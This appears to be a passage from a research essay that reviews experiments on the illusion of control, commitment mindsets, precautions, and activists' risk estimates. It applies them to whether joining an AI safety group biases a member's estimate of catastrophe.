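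Klusowski and colleagues then ran 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants. They expected the effect to be robust. In the first nine experiments, some people chose lottery numbers, colors or chocolates, and others received random ones. The table gives four typical results, followed by a tenth experiment in which choosing actually helped.

| What people chose or received | Answer | Chose | Did not choose |
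|---|---|---|---|
| Three numbers from six, one of which would win | Felt likelihood of winning, from 1 to 9 | 5.49 | 5.45 |
| One number from six, one of which would win | Bet, out of $0.50 | $0.21 | $0.21 |
| One number from six, with an unknown number of winners | Bet | $0.27 | $0.26 |
| One of four identical-looking chocolates | Expected satisfaction, from 1 to 9 | 6.03 | 5.94 |
| One number from six, each with a different chance of winning | Bet, out of $0.50 | $0.25 | $0.20 |

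None of the differences in the first four rows was statistically significant, and in some of the other experiments the choosers were slightly less confident. In the chocolate experiment, the researchers let a separate group decide whether to choose their own chocolate, and 69% preferred a random one.

The researchers included the experiment in the last row to check that people bet more when choosing improves their odds. Participants who chose could pick a number with a 60% chance of winning, whereas a random number had a 35% chance on average. This advantage of up to 25 percentage points raised the average bet by only 5 cents, so the bets would probably not have revealed an illusion of control worth two or three points.

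Asking for probabilities did reveal a difference of about that size. In four further experiments, people saw two, three or four identical-looking boxes and learned that one would win them a bonus. With two boxes, those who chose one put their chance of winning at 50.9% on average, and those who received one at random put it at 49.0%. The averages were 35.6% and 32.1% with three boxes, 35.7% and 33.7% in a second experiment with three, and 28.1% and 25.7% with four. But in each experiment, 76% to 85% of participants gave the chance implied by the number of boxes, so a minority produced the whole effect.

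### Choosing the box one already believes in

Some people may have thought from the start that one box was luckier than the others. They take that box if they can choose, but usually end up with a different one if they can't. The choosers will then report higher chances even though choosing has not changed anyone's estimate for any box.

Suppose that 15% of people think one of three boxes has a 50% chance and the other two have 25% each, and that everyone else thinks the boxes are equal. (These numbers are made up.) The average estimate among people who choose will be:

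$$0.85 \times 33.3\% + 0.15 \times 50\% = 35.8\%$$

Among people who receive a random box, the superstitious ones get their favorite only a third of the time. Their estimates average 33.3%, the same as everyone else's. The two groups therefore differ by 2.5 points, about the same as in the real experiments.

Klusowski and colleagues tested this explanation in their last two experiments, with about 600 people in each. Some people gave a probability for every box before any selection, some after choosing a box, and some after receiving one at random. The researchers looked at the highest probability each person gave. If choosing creates an illusion, people who had thought the boxes equal should start to favor the one they picked, and the highest probability should rise.

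Choosing a box did not raise the highest chance that people gave to any one box. In one experiment this rating averaged 39.9% before selection and 38.4% after, and in the other it averaged 38.0% before and 37.3% after. Among the people who answered before selection, about a third in the first experiment and a quarter in the second gave the boxes unequal chances, although they had been told in the instructions that the chances were equal.

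Monson and colleagues repeated the last of these experiments with 3,064 people. Of those who had chosen a box, 22.0% gave the boxes unequal chances, compared with 22.2% of those who had received one and 20.7% of those who answered before selection. Comparing the first two groups, they found the data 50 times more likely if choosing made no difference than if it made one. People who believed in horoscopes, fate or lucky numbers were much more likely to give unequal chances, and so were gamblers with more symptoms of problem gambling.

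Some evidence does support an illusion of control. In *The deployment of personal luck* (2002), Wohl and Enzle reported that having a choice in a game of chance made people feel luckier and more likely to win. In *Opioidergic and dopaminergic manipulation of gambling tendencies*, male recreational gamblers played a simulated slot machine and rated their chances higher when they chose the icon than when the computer chose it, a large effect. However, gamblers who already thought a certain icon was lucky would choose it whenever they could, so that belief could explain their higher ratings.

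Clark and Wohl accept that choosing changes very little, but they doubt that this refutes Langer. Real lottery players pick birthdays, or avoid runs such as 1-2-3-4-5-6 because they think such runs are unlikely. In their view, choice is one of many things that can strengthen an almost magical belief that the game is more than chance. They also report that Ladouceur's group, after its early failures, asked experienced gamblers to say their thoughts aloud while playing a slot machine or roulette, and most of what the gamblers said was irrational. Perhaps people reason worse during a game than when a researcher asks them for a number, though regular gamblers may differ from other people to begin with.

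The new experiments leave most of Langer's theory untested, because neither Klusowski's group nor Monson's varied competition, familiarity or involvement. Monson and colleagues say that a longer or more engaging task might give a different result. Klusowski and colleagues do cite a 2009 gambling study by Martinez, Bonnefon and Hoskens, whose title attributes increased risk taking to "active involvement, not illusory control." People who take part in a gamble may take more risks without believing they can affect the outcome.

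### Early wins and lucky streaks

Success seems to affect people's expectations more reliably than choice does. In 1975, Langer and Roth asked people to predict 30 coin flips and secretly fixed the feedback so that everyone was told they were right 15 times. Some people had most of their successes in the first half, some had most in the second half, and the rest had them evenly spread. Langer and Roth expected early successes to persuade people that they were skilled at predicting coin flips. When asked how many of the next 100 flips they would predict correctly, the early winners said 54 on average, the even group 51 and the late winners 49.

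The right answer is 50, so even the early winners were off by only four. When Sweeney, Benassi and Drevno repeated the experiment in 1980, the early winners again gave higher estimates than the late winners. But the early winners' average was not significantly above 50, while the late winners' was significantly below it, so the clearest error was underestimation by people who had started badly.

Eben, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Outcome sequences and illusion of control*, repeated the study online with 289 people. Early winners again rated their own ability to predict the coin higher than other participants rated theirs, though the effect was smaller than expected. A companion paper found the same in two experiments with 600 people each, and also tested whether feeling in control changes how quickly people play after a loss. FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in an online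 atlas of replications, lists the first paper as a success and the second as mixed.

Early wins do not always increase felt control. Ejova, Navarro and Delfabbro (2013), in *Success-slope effects on the illusion of control and on remembered success-frequency*, had 334 people play a soccer-themed version of a slot machine. All of them won 8 of the 48 rounds, but they felt most in control when their wins became more frequent over time. An earlier researcher had suggested that late wins create an impression of learning. Ejova and colleagues also object that Langer and Roth asked people how many coin flips they had predicted correctly and how many they would predict in future, because the answers may depend as much on memory as on felt control.

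The most informative recent experiments left people's success to chance instead of fixing the feedback. *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events* (Roberts, Hastie and Todorov, 2025) reports experiments in which more than 12,000 people predicted real or virtual coin tosses. Everyone should have expected to get 10 of the next 20 right, but each extra success raised the number people expected by between 0.67 and 1.20, depending on the experiment. Luckier people also made riskier bets. Those who knew more about probability were less confident overall, but luck affected them just as much.

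Very lucky participants often expected only slightly more than 10 correct predictions. Very unlucky participants expected fewer than 10, and their estimates were further from 10, particularly with virtual coins, perhaps because they suspected the program. Taking part in a game of chance can therefore make people too pessimistic as well as too optimistic, depending on how the game goes.

### How people work out whether they have control

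In 1998, Suzanne Thompson and colleagues proposed that people judge their control by a rule of thumb, feeling in control when they intended an outcome and it seemed to follow from what they did. Someone who presses a button to close a lift's doors and sees them close will feel that the button worked, even if it is disconnected.

The rule often gives the right answer, but it leaves out what would have happened otherwise. A better measure of control is the difference that an action makes to the probability of the outcome:

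$$\text{control} = P(\text{outcome if one acts}) - P(\text{outcome if one does not})$$

Suppose a light comes on 75% of the time whether or not a person presses a key. Pressing the key makes no difference, so the person has no control. But someone who wants the light on and keeps pressing will see it come on three times out of four. *Perceiving Control Over Aversive and Fearful Events Can Alter How We Experience Those Events* describes a similar case in which people try to make a happy face appear by pressing one of two keys. When the face appears 75% of the time whatever they press, they report some control, and when it appears 25% of the time, they report little or none.

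People who act constantly also have trouble judging their control, because they rarely see what happens when they do nothing. In *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control*, participants decided whether to give a medicine to imaginary patients. The medicine had no effect, but patients often recovered anyway. People with a gambling disorder rated its effectiveness at about 71 on average, and a comparison group rated it at 57. The more often participants gave the medicine, the more effective they thought it was (a correlation of .42). Clark and Wohl note that instructions to think analytically reduce this illusion. In one experiment, people asked to work out their level of control acted about half the time and judged it accurately, whereas people trying to get the outcome acted at almost every opportunity and greatly overestimated their control.

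Thompson's account may also explain why early wins have more effect than choosing a box. People in the box experiments answered before they knew whether they had won, so they had an intention and an action but no outcome that could seem to follow from the action.

### Underestimating real control

People have no control over the outcome of a game of chance, so experiments with these games can detect overestimates of control but not underestimates. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011) therefore varied how much control people had. Those with little control tended to overestimate it, and those with a lot tended to underestimate it.

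People could overestimate their control when they have none, and underestimate it when they have complete control, without any special tendency to feel powerful. Suppose people rate their control from 0 to 100, and their impressions are 10 points too high half the time and 10 points too low the other half. If they have 50, their answers average 50. If they have none, half of them answer 10 and the rest answer 0, because ratings can't go below 0, so the average is 5. If they have complete control, the average is 95. Collins (2016), in *The illusion of the illusion of control*, likewise suggests that imperfect information may explain the illusion better than bias does.

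Dunn and Wilson found in 1990 that the illusion of control was weaker when a risky decision had larger consequences, which is some evidence that people are more careful when more is at stake. This may not apply to judgments of human extinction, because a person who gives a catastrophe estimate at a meeting usually loses nothing if it is wrong.

### Lotteries and campaigns

Researchers know that a lottery player has no influence on the draw, but an AI safety group's influence on the chance of catastrophe is unknown and probably not zero. Experiments showing that people overestimate their control over coin tosses therefore don't show that Ruth is under an illusion if she thinks her group has made a difference. She would be wrong only if she overestimated that difference. If she believes the group has reduced the risk by 5 percentage points when it has reduced it by 0.1, that error alone makes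 her estimate of the risk 4.9 points too low.

People seem likely to overestimate a group's influence when it is tiny, as the results of Gino and colleagues would suggest, because almost every wrong guess about a tiny quantity is too high. But someone who has never been to a meeting could make the same mistake, so it does not show that joining makes people more optimistic. The same research suggests that a person with a lot of real control, such as the head of an AI company, might underestimate it.

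The experiments with boxes are a closer parallel. People chose the box they already thought was lucky, which made it look as if choosing had caused the belief. Similarly, people who think AI catastrophe can be prevented may be more likely to join a group that tries to prevent it. A survey could then find that members had more faith in the group's work than outsiders did, even if joining had changed nobody's mind. Klusowski and colleagues could separate the two explanations because they also asked people about their beliefs before they chose.

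Ruth also resembles the participants with the imaginary medicine. She wants there to be no catastrophe, she works to prevent one, and each year none happens. By Thompson's rule, that could feel like success. She can't rerun the year without her group to see whether the result would have been different. This extrapolates from short laboratory tasks with dozens of quick results, and an uneventful year may not feel much like success to someone who expects the danger to arrive later.

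When a campaign has a result, such as a law that passes or fails, its members learn something about their influence. A lucky coin prediction gives no information about the next one, so the people Roberts and colleagues studied should not have changed their expectations at all. But Ruth should change hers somewhat if a legislator adopts her group's proposal. The coin experiments suggest that she might change them too much, and that a defeat could lower her hopes more than a victory would raise them. In that case, involvement might increase her catastrophe estimate.

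Lottery players also do very little. Even in Langer's Study 6, they only waited a few days for their numbers, whereas Ruth decided to do something about a danger and then spent months doing it. The decision itself may matter, because Gollwitzer and Kinney found in 1989 that people intent on carrying out a goal they had chosen were more prone to an illusion of control than people still deciding whether to act.

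## Studies of people before and after they commit or take a precaution

In Gollwitzer and Kinney's 1989 experiment, half the participants considered the pros and cons of a major change in their own lives that they were still unsure about, such as moving to another city. The other half planned when, where and how to carry out a decision they had already made. Everyone then tried to turn on a light by either pressing a button or leaving it alone, though neither choice had any effect on the light.

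Gollwitzer (2003), in *Why We Thought That Action Mind-Sets Affect Illusions of Control*, hypothesizes that people who are still choosing a goal (a deliberative mindset) can judge accurately what they control, while people who are planning how to reach a chosen goal (an implemental mindset) become too optimistic about it.

When the light came on often, the planners believed they had controlled it, and the deliberators did not. Taylor and Gollwitzer (1995) report in *Effects of Mindset on Positive Illusions* that a comparison group, which did neither exercise, had a significantly stronger illusion of control than the deliberators but only tended to have a weaker one than the planners. The clearest effect therefore came from weighing a decision, which made people more realistic. Someone who feels more in control after she stops deciding and starts planning may partly be returning to her usual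 sense of control.

### Planning a project and feeling safe

Taylor and Gollwitzer tested whether the same exercises would change how vulnerable people felt to ordinary misfortunes. In their first study, students spent 30 to 40 minutes either weighing a decision or planning a project. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they and the average student of their sex were to experience five events, including a car accident, divorce and a mugging. The researchers scored comparative optimism by the indirect method, adding up the differences between the two ratings. The planners scored 9.71, or nearly two points per event, compared with 6.00 for the deliberators and 6.05 for a comparison group.

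The second study, with 101 participants, separated dangers that other students had rated as controllable (such as divorce and a drinking problem) from uncontrollable ones (such as diabetes and losing a limb). There were four of each, so the most optimistic possible score was 24.

| Dangers | Weighed a decision | Did neither exercise | Planned a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrollable | 2.35 | 2.97 | 5.03 |
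| Controllable | 3.41 | 3.10 | 8.26 |

Planning made people feel safer, especially from controllable dangers, which fits the idea that planners feel able to avoid trouble. But planners also felt safer from uncontrollable dangers, so perceived control may not be the whole explanation.

The projects participants planned, such as finishing a degree or finding a good job, mostly had nothing to do with dangers such as being mugged. The planners had therefore not learned anything reassuring about the dangers or taken precautions against them. A better mood does not seem to explain the results either. Weighing a decision made people much gloomier, but the differences in how vulnerable participants felt remained when Taylor and Gollwitzer controlled for mood.

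The weak point is the comparison group, whose members filled in the questionnaires together in a classroom, in about ten minutes, while everyone else took part individually. This difference matters because only comparison with this group can show whether planning makes people feel safer or weighing a decision makes them feel less safe.

In a third study, eighty male students in Munich reflected on a personal issue and then wrote down their thoughts. Those who were still undecided listed an average of 1.65 good consequences and 1.85 bad ones. Those who had decided but not started listed 1.20 good and 0.24 bad, although the researchers had asked them to consider whether they had chosen correctly. Those who had already started listed 0.62 good and 0.14 bad. Some of this difference is to be expected, because people tend to choose projects with few drawbacks. Still, the results suggest that Ruth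 would spend less time thinking about the case against her group's work after joining than she did while deciding.

### A more careful replication

Keller and Gollwitzer (2017), in *Mindsets Affect Risk Perception and Risk-Taking Behavior*, repeated the second study with 114 German high school students and a better comparison group, whose members searched for the letter "m" in a Czech text under the same conditions as everyone else. For four controllable dangers, the planners scored 7.69, the comparison group 6.21 and the deliberators 5.60. The groups did not differ significantly for uncontrollable dangers.

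The gap between planners and deliberators was about half a standard deviation, smaller than the 0.69 Keller and Gollwitzer had expected from the original research. In raw points, the gap was less than half as large as in 1995, though the two studies covered different sets of dangers. Nearly half of the gap came from one item, committing a felony. People choose whether to commit a felony, so a low rating may reflect an intention to stay out of trouble as much as a forecast.

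The evidence that planning itself made people feel safer is weaker. The difference between the planners and the comparison group was not statistically significant (p = .083). It became significant when the researchers controlled for negative mood (p = .024), but the students reported their mood after rating the misfortunes, so thinking about the misfortunes could have affected their mood.

In a second experiment, 75 university students pumped up virtual balloons. Each pump earned €0.05, but a balloon that burst was worth nothing. On balloons that didn't burst, the planners averaged 46 pumps, the comparison group 46 and the deliberators 38. Weighing a decision made people more cautious than the comparison group and planning made no difference, whereas in the first experiment the comparison group had been closer to the deliberators. Pumping more was not necessarily a mistake, because most people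 stop too early to earn the most money. Keller and Gollwitzer also cite two earlier studies of risky choices with conflicting results. In one, planning made women take more risks than deliberating did, and men fewer. The other found no difference.

These experiments questioned participants only within minutes of the exercise. In the first 1995 study, the effects got weaker from one questionnaire to the next, possibly because they were wearing off, although the order of the questionnaires made no difference in the second study. Ruth's involvement lasted for months. She might have kept returning to a planning frame of mind every time the group met, but she might also have stopped to reconsider now and then.

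A larger problem is that the published scores measure only comparative optimism, which doesn't apply to a shared risk such as extinction. Planning might lower people's estimates of that risk, but these experiments can't show that it does.

Keller and Gollwitzer suggest that commitment could also affect estimates through selective updating. In studies of this effect, people change their estimates of their own risk more after good news than after bad news. Keller and Gollwitzer expect planners to do this more than deliberators, because planning makes people less open-minded. If they are right, Ruth could read a balanced set of papers over the summer and remember them all accurately, but be moved mainly by the reassuring ones. However, they also cite a 2014 study by Garrett and Sharot, in which people did not show this bias to a similar degree when they estimated how common a misfortune was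 in the population. Estimating the chance of extinction is more like estimating how common a misfortune is than estimating one's own risk of cancer.

### Deciding to test for radon

Weinstein and Lyon studied people who were thinking about a precaution against the danger they were judging, whereas the mindset experiments had deliberately used projects unrelated to the dangers. In *Mindset optimistic bias about personal risk and health protective behaviour* (1999), they used an experiment with 1,346 homeowners in an area with high levels of radon, a radioactive gas that can build up in houses and cause lung cancer. The homeowners watched a video about why they needed to test for radon, a video about how to test, or both. The researchers measured their optimism before and after the videos and recorded who bought a test kit.

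If the mindset theory applied here, thinking about how to test their homes for radon should have made people more optimistic, but Weinstein and Lyon found no support for this. They concluded that optimism about one's own risk is an obstacle to taking precautions, and that people need to accept that they are vulnerable before they will act. According to Keller and Gollwitzer, homeowners who had decided to test judged their own risk to be higher than undecided homeowners judged theirs, even after watching a video with new information about radon.

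Keller and Gollwitzer reply that deciding to test for radon differs from planning a project unrelated to the risk being estimated. They think a proper test of the theory would have asked the homeowners about risks unrelated to radon. That is a fair defense, but it makes the theory less useful for understanding Ruth. She joined a group that works on the danger she was estimating, so she is more like the homeowners than like a student who plans a job search and then thinks about muggings.

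The radon result has limits too. People who already thought their risk was high were probably more likely to decide to test, so the decision may not have raised anyone's estimate. Testing also only detects radon and doesn't remove it, so buying a kit gave people no reason to feel safer.

Weinstein's research on radon treats deciding, planning and acting as separate steps. *A Model of the Precaution Adoption Process* (1992) describes seven stages, from never having heard of a danger to keeping up a precaution against it. Someone "planning to act but not yet having acted" is in a different stage from someone still deciding. *Experimental Evidence for Stages of Health Behavior Change* (1998), which reports the experiment with the videos, tested whether different obstacles hold people back at different stages. If so, believing that one is at risk might matter a great deal when someone is deciding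 whether to act, and much less once she only has to find time to do it. A study that groups together everyone who has "got involved" would miss this difference.

### Lowering an estimate after a vaccination

Unlike a radon test, a vaccine reduces the danger. In *Risk Perceptions and Their Relation to Risk Behavior*, Brewer, Weinstein and colleagues (2004) distinguish three easily confused claims about precautions. The behavior motivation hypothesis is that people take precautions because they think they are at risk. The risk reappraisal hypothesis is that people lower their estimate of risk after taking a precaution they believe is effective. The accuracy hypothesis is that people who have taken a precaution see themselves, correctly, as safer than people who haven't.

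All three can be true of the same people. Consider the vaccine against Lyme disease, an infection that ticks spread. Infection Control Today's *Study looks whether vaccines promote false sense security* puts its effectiveness at about 80%. A vaccinated person's risk is then:

$$\text{risk after} = \text{risk before} \times (1 - 0.8)$$

Suppose that hikers in some town have a 10% chance of catching Lyme disease over several years, and office workers a 3% chance. All the hikers get vaccinated, none of the office workers do, and everyone knows their own risk exactly. (These numbers are made up.)

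| Group | Estimate before the vaccine | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hikers, all vaccinated | 10% | 2% |
| Office workers, none vaccinated | 3% | 3% |

The hikers got vaccinated because their risk was high. But a researcher who surveyed the town only afterwards would find that vaccinated people estimated their risk as lower than unvaccinated people did. She might conclude that feeling at risk discourages vaccination, when the opposite is true. If the vaccine had been 70% effective, both groups would have estimated their risk at 3%, and she might have concluded that perceived risk has nothing to do with vaccination.

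This is a practical problem for health research. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) reviewed 34 studies of adult vaccination in *Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Risk Perception and Health Behavior*. They note that the relationship between perceived risk and behavior often looks weak, and attribute this partly to poor measurement and analysis.

Asimakopoulou, Hoorens and colleagues (2020), in *Comparative optimism about infection and recovery from COVID‐19*, surveyed 645 adults in the UK during lockdown. Most thought they were less likely than the average person of their age and sex to catch the virus in the next month, but about half thought they were more likely than average to catch it in the next year. The paper suggests that optimism may have led some people to break the lockdown rules. Keeping the rules could equally have made people optimistic, since someone who hardly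 left the house had good reason to expect a safe month. Both explanations could be true of different people, and the survey can't separate them because it recorded answers at a single moment.

Brewer and colleagues avoided this problem by interviewing people about Lyme disease twice, first as the vaccine became available and again 18 months later. People who initially thought their risk was higher were much more likely to get vaccinated (odds ratio 5.81, 95% confidence interval 2.63 to 12.82). If 10% of the people with low estimates had been vaccinated, for example, this odds ratio would mean that about 39% of those with high estimates had been.

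Vaccination lowered people's estimates of their own risk, and vaccinated people afterwards saw themselves as at less risk than unvaccinated people did (odds ratio 0.44, 95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.91). Anyone who looked only at these final answers would have concluded that higher perceived risk made people less likely to get vaccinated.

This is the best evidence here that people lower their estimates after they act, because it compares the same people's estimates of the same danger before and after vaccination. The researchers did not assign the vaccine at random, so something else could explain the drop. People who sought vaccination tended to start with high estimates, and high estimates tend to fall by themselves. But that would be expected to bring their estimates down only towards everyone else's level, and they ended up below it.

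The study shows that vaccinated people were right to think they were safer than unvaccinated people, but not whether they lowered their estimates by the right amount. If vaccination cut a hiker's risk from 10% to 2%, an estimate of 2% would be correct and an estimate of zero would be overconfident, but both would count as lowered estimates. The study therefore can't separate any additional effect of feeling in control from the justified decrease.

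### Does one precaution stop people from taking another?

"Single-action bias", a term usually attributed to the psychologist Elke Weber, is the claim that people who take one step against a danger feel less worried and then take no further steps, even when more would help. If this is true, someone might write one letter to a legislator about AI, feel less worried, and stop going to meetings about it.

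Single-action bias means that taking a first precaution relieves people's worry, and that this relief stops them from doing more. Each part needs its own evidence. Finding that most people take only one precaution would not establish either part. A farmer who buys drought insurance but doesn't install irrigation may have run out of money, or may have worked out that the insurance covers most of the loss. A direct test would randomly assign some people to take a first precaution, measure their worry before and after it, and count what they did next. The research on mindsets and on Lyme disease does not provide such a test. Brewer's finding that people felt less at risk after vaccination is compatible with single-action bias, but people who simply understood what a vaccine does would also feel less at risk.

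Risk compensation is a similar idea that concerns perceived risk instead of worry. In *Risk Compensation and Vaccination*, Brewer, Cuite and colleagues (2007) describe it as vaccinated people cutting back on other precautions because they think their risk is lower. For example, someone might stop checking for ticks after a Lyme vaccination. That can be sensible if the vaccine has removed most of the danger, and it is a mistake only when the other precautions are still worth the trouble.

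Feeling safer after a first step may not do much to reduce later precautions. Keller and Gollwitzer cite a 2014 meta-analysis by Sheeran, Harris and Epton of attempts to make people feel more at risk. The successful attempts raised perceived risk by 0.75 standard deviations on average, but changed behavior by only 0.25. If reductions in perceived risk work similarly, a moderate fall after one precaution would lead people to take only slightly fewer others.

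In a 2012 study by Nenkov and Gollwitzer, some people thought over a goal they had already decided to pursue, and others thought over a goal they were still undecided about. The first group became more committed and were three and a half times as likely to visit a website with information about their goal. Deciding to do something may therefore lead people to do more, which is the opposite of single-action bias. But visiting a website is easy, and the study did not test what happens after someone has taken a precaution and had time to feel relieved.

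Single-action bias concerns worry, so it would not necessarily change how likely people think a catastrophe is, but it could distort a survey. A volunteer who writes one letter and stops worrying may also stop attending the meetings where the survey is conducted. The remaining members would be those who still worried, so surveying them could make involvement look less calming than it is.

### A vaccine and a campaign

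Ruth's estimate fell from 30% to 20%, which would be the correct response to a precaution that removes a third of the danger. Researchers can measure how much of the danger a vaccine removes by comparing infections among people who did and didn't receive it. They can't do this for a letter to a legislator, because everybody shares a single outcome. The letter's effect is unknown, though it is surely far smaller than a third.

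A vaccinated hiker also has good reason to give a lower estimate than an unvaccinated one, because people don't catch Lyme disease from one another and the vaccine protects only her. Ruth's colleagues at the hospital, however, benefit as much as she does from whatever her group achieves, so if they knew everything she knew, they should lower their estimates by the same amount.

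## Surveys of campaigners against nuclear war and climate change

Extinction would affect everyone or no one, so a sense of control could lower people's estimates of how likely it is only by changing what they expect to happen to the whole world.

Nuclear war falls between extinction and a personal danger such as a car crash. Everyone in a country faces the same chance that a war breaks out, but people's chances of living through it differ. Someone with a stocked shelter in the mountains is better placed than someone who lives beside a missile base. For any one person:

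$$P(\text{I die in a nuclear war}) = P(\text{war}) \times P(\text{I die if there is a war})$$

Digging a shelter lowers a person's chance of dying if nuclear war happens, while campaigning for disarmament is an attempt to lower the chance of war. Most research on perceived control concerns precautions more like the shelter, such as driving carefully or using condoms. Extinction would kill everyone, so people can reduce their risk only by making extinction less likely.

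For perceived control to lower a person's estimate of a shared risk, the person has to believe that people acting together can prevent the event and that they probably will. An employee may be sure that a strike would save her factory but still expect the factory to close, because she doubts that enough of her colleagues will walk out. So a strong efficacy belief about a shared risk doesn't necessarily lead to a low estimate.

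### Activists in East Lansing

The closest precedent for AI safety activism is probably the campaign against nuclear weapons in the 1980s, whose members were also trying to prevent a disaster that had never happened. Darland (1985) gave a long questionnaire to 34 activists and 59 non-activists for a master's thesis at Michigan State University, *Attitudes Toward Nuclear Disarmament and Antinuclear Activism*. Most of the activists belonged to local peace groups, including a chapter of Physicians for Social Responsibility, which taught the public about the medical effects of nuclear war.

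Darland asked people how likely a nuclear war was within five years, 20 years and their lifetime. They answered each question on a scale from 0 (almost impossible) to 6 (almost inevitable), with 3 meaning a 50–50 chance, and she added the three answers together. She measured efficacy with a 13-item scale. Agreeing with the statement "People like me have no say in what government does," for example, lowered a person's score. She asked four more questions about how well particular protest strategies worked.

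| Scale | Possible range | Activists | Non-activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of nuclear war | 0 to 18 | 12.1 | 7.6 |
| Efficacy | 13 to 91 | 67.1 | 56.9 |
| Effectiveness of protest strategies | 0 to 12 | 7.0 | 5.8 |

All three differences were statistically significant. On the average likelihood question, the activists were about one step above even odds and the non-activists half a step below. The activists felt more able to make a difference, but they also thought war more likely. If a sense of control were the main influence on their estimates, they would be expected to think war less likely.

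This is more striking because the efficacy scale includes the item "Nuclear war is probably inevitable," and agreeing with it lowers a person's score. People who expect a war should therefore tend to score low on efficacy, yet the activists scored high on both scales. The activists were also older, with an average age of 37.7 compared with 28.9 for the non-activists. Having fewer years left to live should have lowered their estimates of the chance of a war in their lifetimes.

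The scale also has weaknesses. Some items ask whether people follow the news and understand national issues, so a high score may partly reflect an interest in politics. Darland assembled the scale after collecting the data, by grouping items that people had answered in similar ways, and she acknowledges that she had too few participants to justify this technique. The questions about protest strategies are more relevant, but they formed an unreliable scale, and the activists' average score of 7 out of 12 does not suggest great confidence.

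The sample was not random. Darland gave some questionnaires to people she knew to be active, and 39 of the non-activists were students on a course about social movements. She expected these students to be more interested in the campaign than most people, which would have made the difference between the groups smaller. But the activists also had about two more years of education than the non-activists. The sample was also small and came from one university town, so it can't be used to estimate how large the difference was among activists elsewhere.

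### Preventable or survivable

Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies of what Americans thought about nuclear war. On average, people in a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of nuclear war within their lifetimes at one-third, and people in a Chicago sample put it at one-half. A comparison of activists in Chicago with the public in Pittsburgh could therefore show a gap of 17 percentage points unrelated to activism.

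About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor. Fiske points out that, combined with their estimates of how likely war was, this meant people gave themselves about a one in three chance of dying from a nuclear attack. Most of them seldom worried about the threat and did nothing about it.

The Chicago study, which Tyler and McGraw published in 1983, also looked at two kinds of people who did act. Antinuclear activists tried to stop a war from happening, while survivalists built shelters, stored food and planned how to evacuate their families. Fiske describes how their views differed:

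| | Antinuclear activists | Survivalists |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of nuclear war | Higher than other people's estimates | Relatively probable |
| Can people prevent it? | Yes | No |
| Can one survive it? | No | Yes |
| Worry | Often more than other people | Little or none |

The survivalists believed they could affect their own survival, which gave them no reason to think war less likely. They could still feel safer than their neighbors, and apparently they did feel calm. The activists believed they could affect whether a war happened, which might lower their estimate of a shared risk. Yet they too gave higher estimates of the likelihood of war than other people did.

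Fiske thought the question was still open. Along with Tyler and McGraw, she cites a 1985 study by Milburn and Watanabe in which activists gave higher estimates, but she lists her own 1983 survey as a contrast. She also saw reasons to expect either result. Activists think about nuclear war often, and imagining an event can make it seem more likely, but people who believe in political action might think that their own and others' activity had reduced the odds.

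Researchers used the television film *The Day After*, broadcast in November 1983, to test the effect of imagining a war. The film showed the aftermath of a nuclear attack. Viewers thought more about nuclear war afterwards, and some reported more worry. Both viewers and non-viewers felt more hopeless. But the film had almost no effect on how likely people thought war was, or on whether they thought they could influence war and peace. Vivid images alone may therefore not explain the activists' high estimates, although watching a film for one evening is very different from thinking about the subject for years. The audience at the Harvard talk on AI did raise their estimates. A speaker who argues that a catastrophe is likely gives listeners a reason to expect one, whereas a film about what a war would be like gives viewers little reason to think one is coming.

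### Did efficacy or alarm come first?

In *People's Reactions to Nuclear War*, Fiske (1987) again reports that political efficacy and frequent thought about the issue seem to distinguish activists. People who already felt capable may have been more likely to join, or campaigning may have made them feel capable. Some evidence in the earlier review favors the first explanation. Activists' political efficacy went together with a broad sense of control over their own lives, and they tended to take part in other kinds of politics. A few months of campaigning against missiles seems unlikely to have produced all of this.

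At least some people probably had high estimates before joining too. Fiske cites research by Wolf and colleagues in which people were more likely to intend to get involved if they thought nuclear war was both likely and severe. Intentions were also stronger among people who thought that they were politically capable and that political action worked. If a peace group recruited such people, they would have had high efficacy and high estimates before they joined.

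To test for causes, McClenney and colleagues ran an experiment in which they gave people a message meant to increase their sense of efficacy, a frightening message, or information alone, and recorded who then took action on nuclear arms control. The frightening message made women more likely to act, but men who received it were less likely to act than men who received either of the other two. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a University of Connecticut record of what appears to be the same research, reports that a sense of power over political events directly affected people's intentions. That result comes from a statistical model of the participants' answers, so it is weaker evidence of cause than the comparison between messages.

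In another study, McClenney and colleagues examined the effects of a film about nuclear war. Whether people saw it seemed to depend on their sense of control over political events, and seeing it had no significant effect on their responses to the threat. A researcher who surveyed viewers only afterwards might have wrongly concluded that the film gave them a sense of control they already had.

All of these experiments concern what leads people to act. None of them tests what acting does to an estimate.

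### Feeling able to act on climate change

Climate change is a less exact parallel for extinction because it is already happening, comes in degrees, and will hurt some people far more than others. But no individual can prevent it by being careful, so efficacy beliefs about it mostly concern what people can achieve together.

Surveys repeatedly find that people who feel more able to combat climate change also feel more threatened by it. *Evidence for motivated control* (Hornsey and colleagues, 2015) reports this relationship among 4,345 Australians. People who think of themselves as "green" might say yes to both kinds of question, so the researchers controlled for green identity, and the relationship remained.

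*Increasing climate efficacy is not a surefire means to promoting climate commitment* (2021) suggests that the threat of climate change itself makes people feel capable. Helplessness in the face of a danger is unpleasant, and people can relieve it by deciding that something can be done, a process called motivated control. In an experiment with 212 Americans, people who read a message that stressed the threat reported more collective efficacy than people who read one that played it down. The increase in perceived risk statistically accounted for the increase in collective efficacy. The messages did not affect how much people thought they could achieve as individuals.

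If motivated control is real, it reverses the order of events usually proposed for activists. Ruth would have become alarmed about the danger first, and her alarm would then have led her to believe in her group, perhaps without justification. The experiment leaves some doubt because it compared a threatening message with a reassuring one. The reassuring message may have lowered people's faith in collective action, perhaps by suggesting that nobody would bother.

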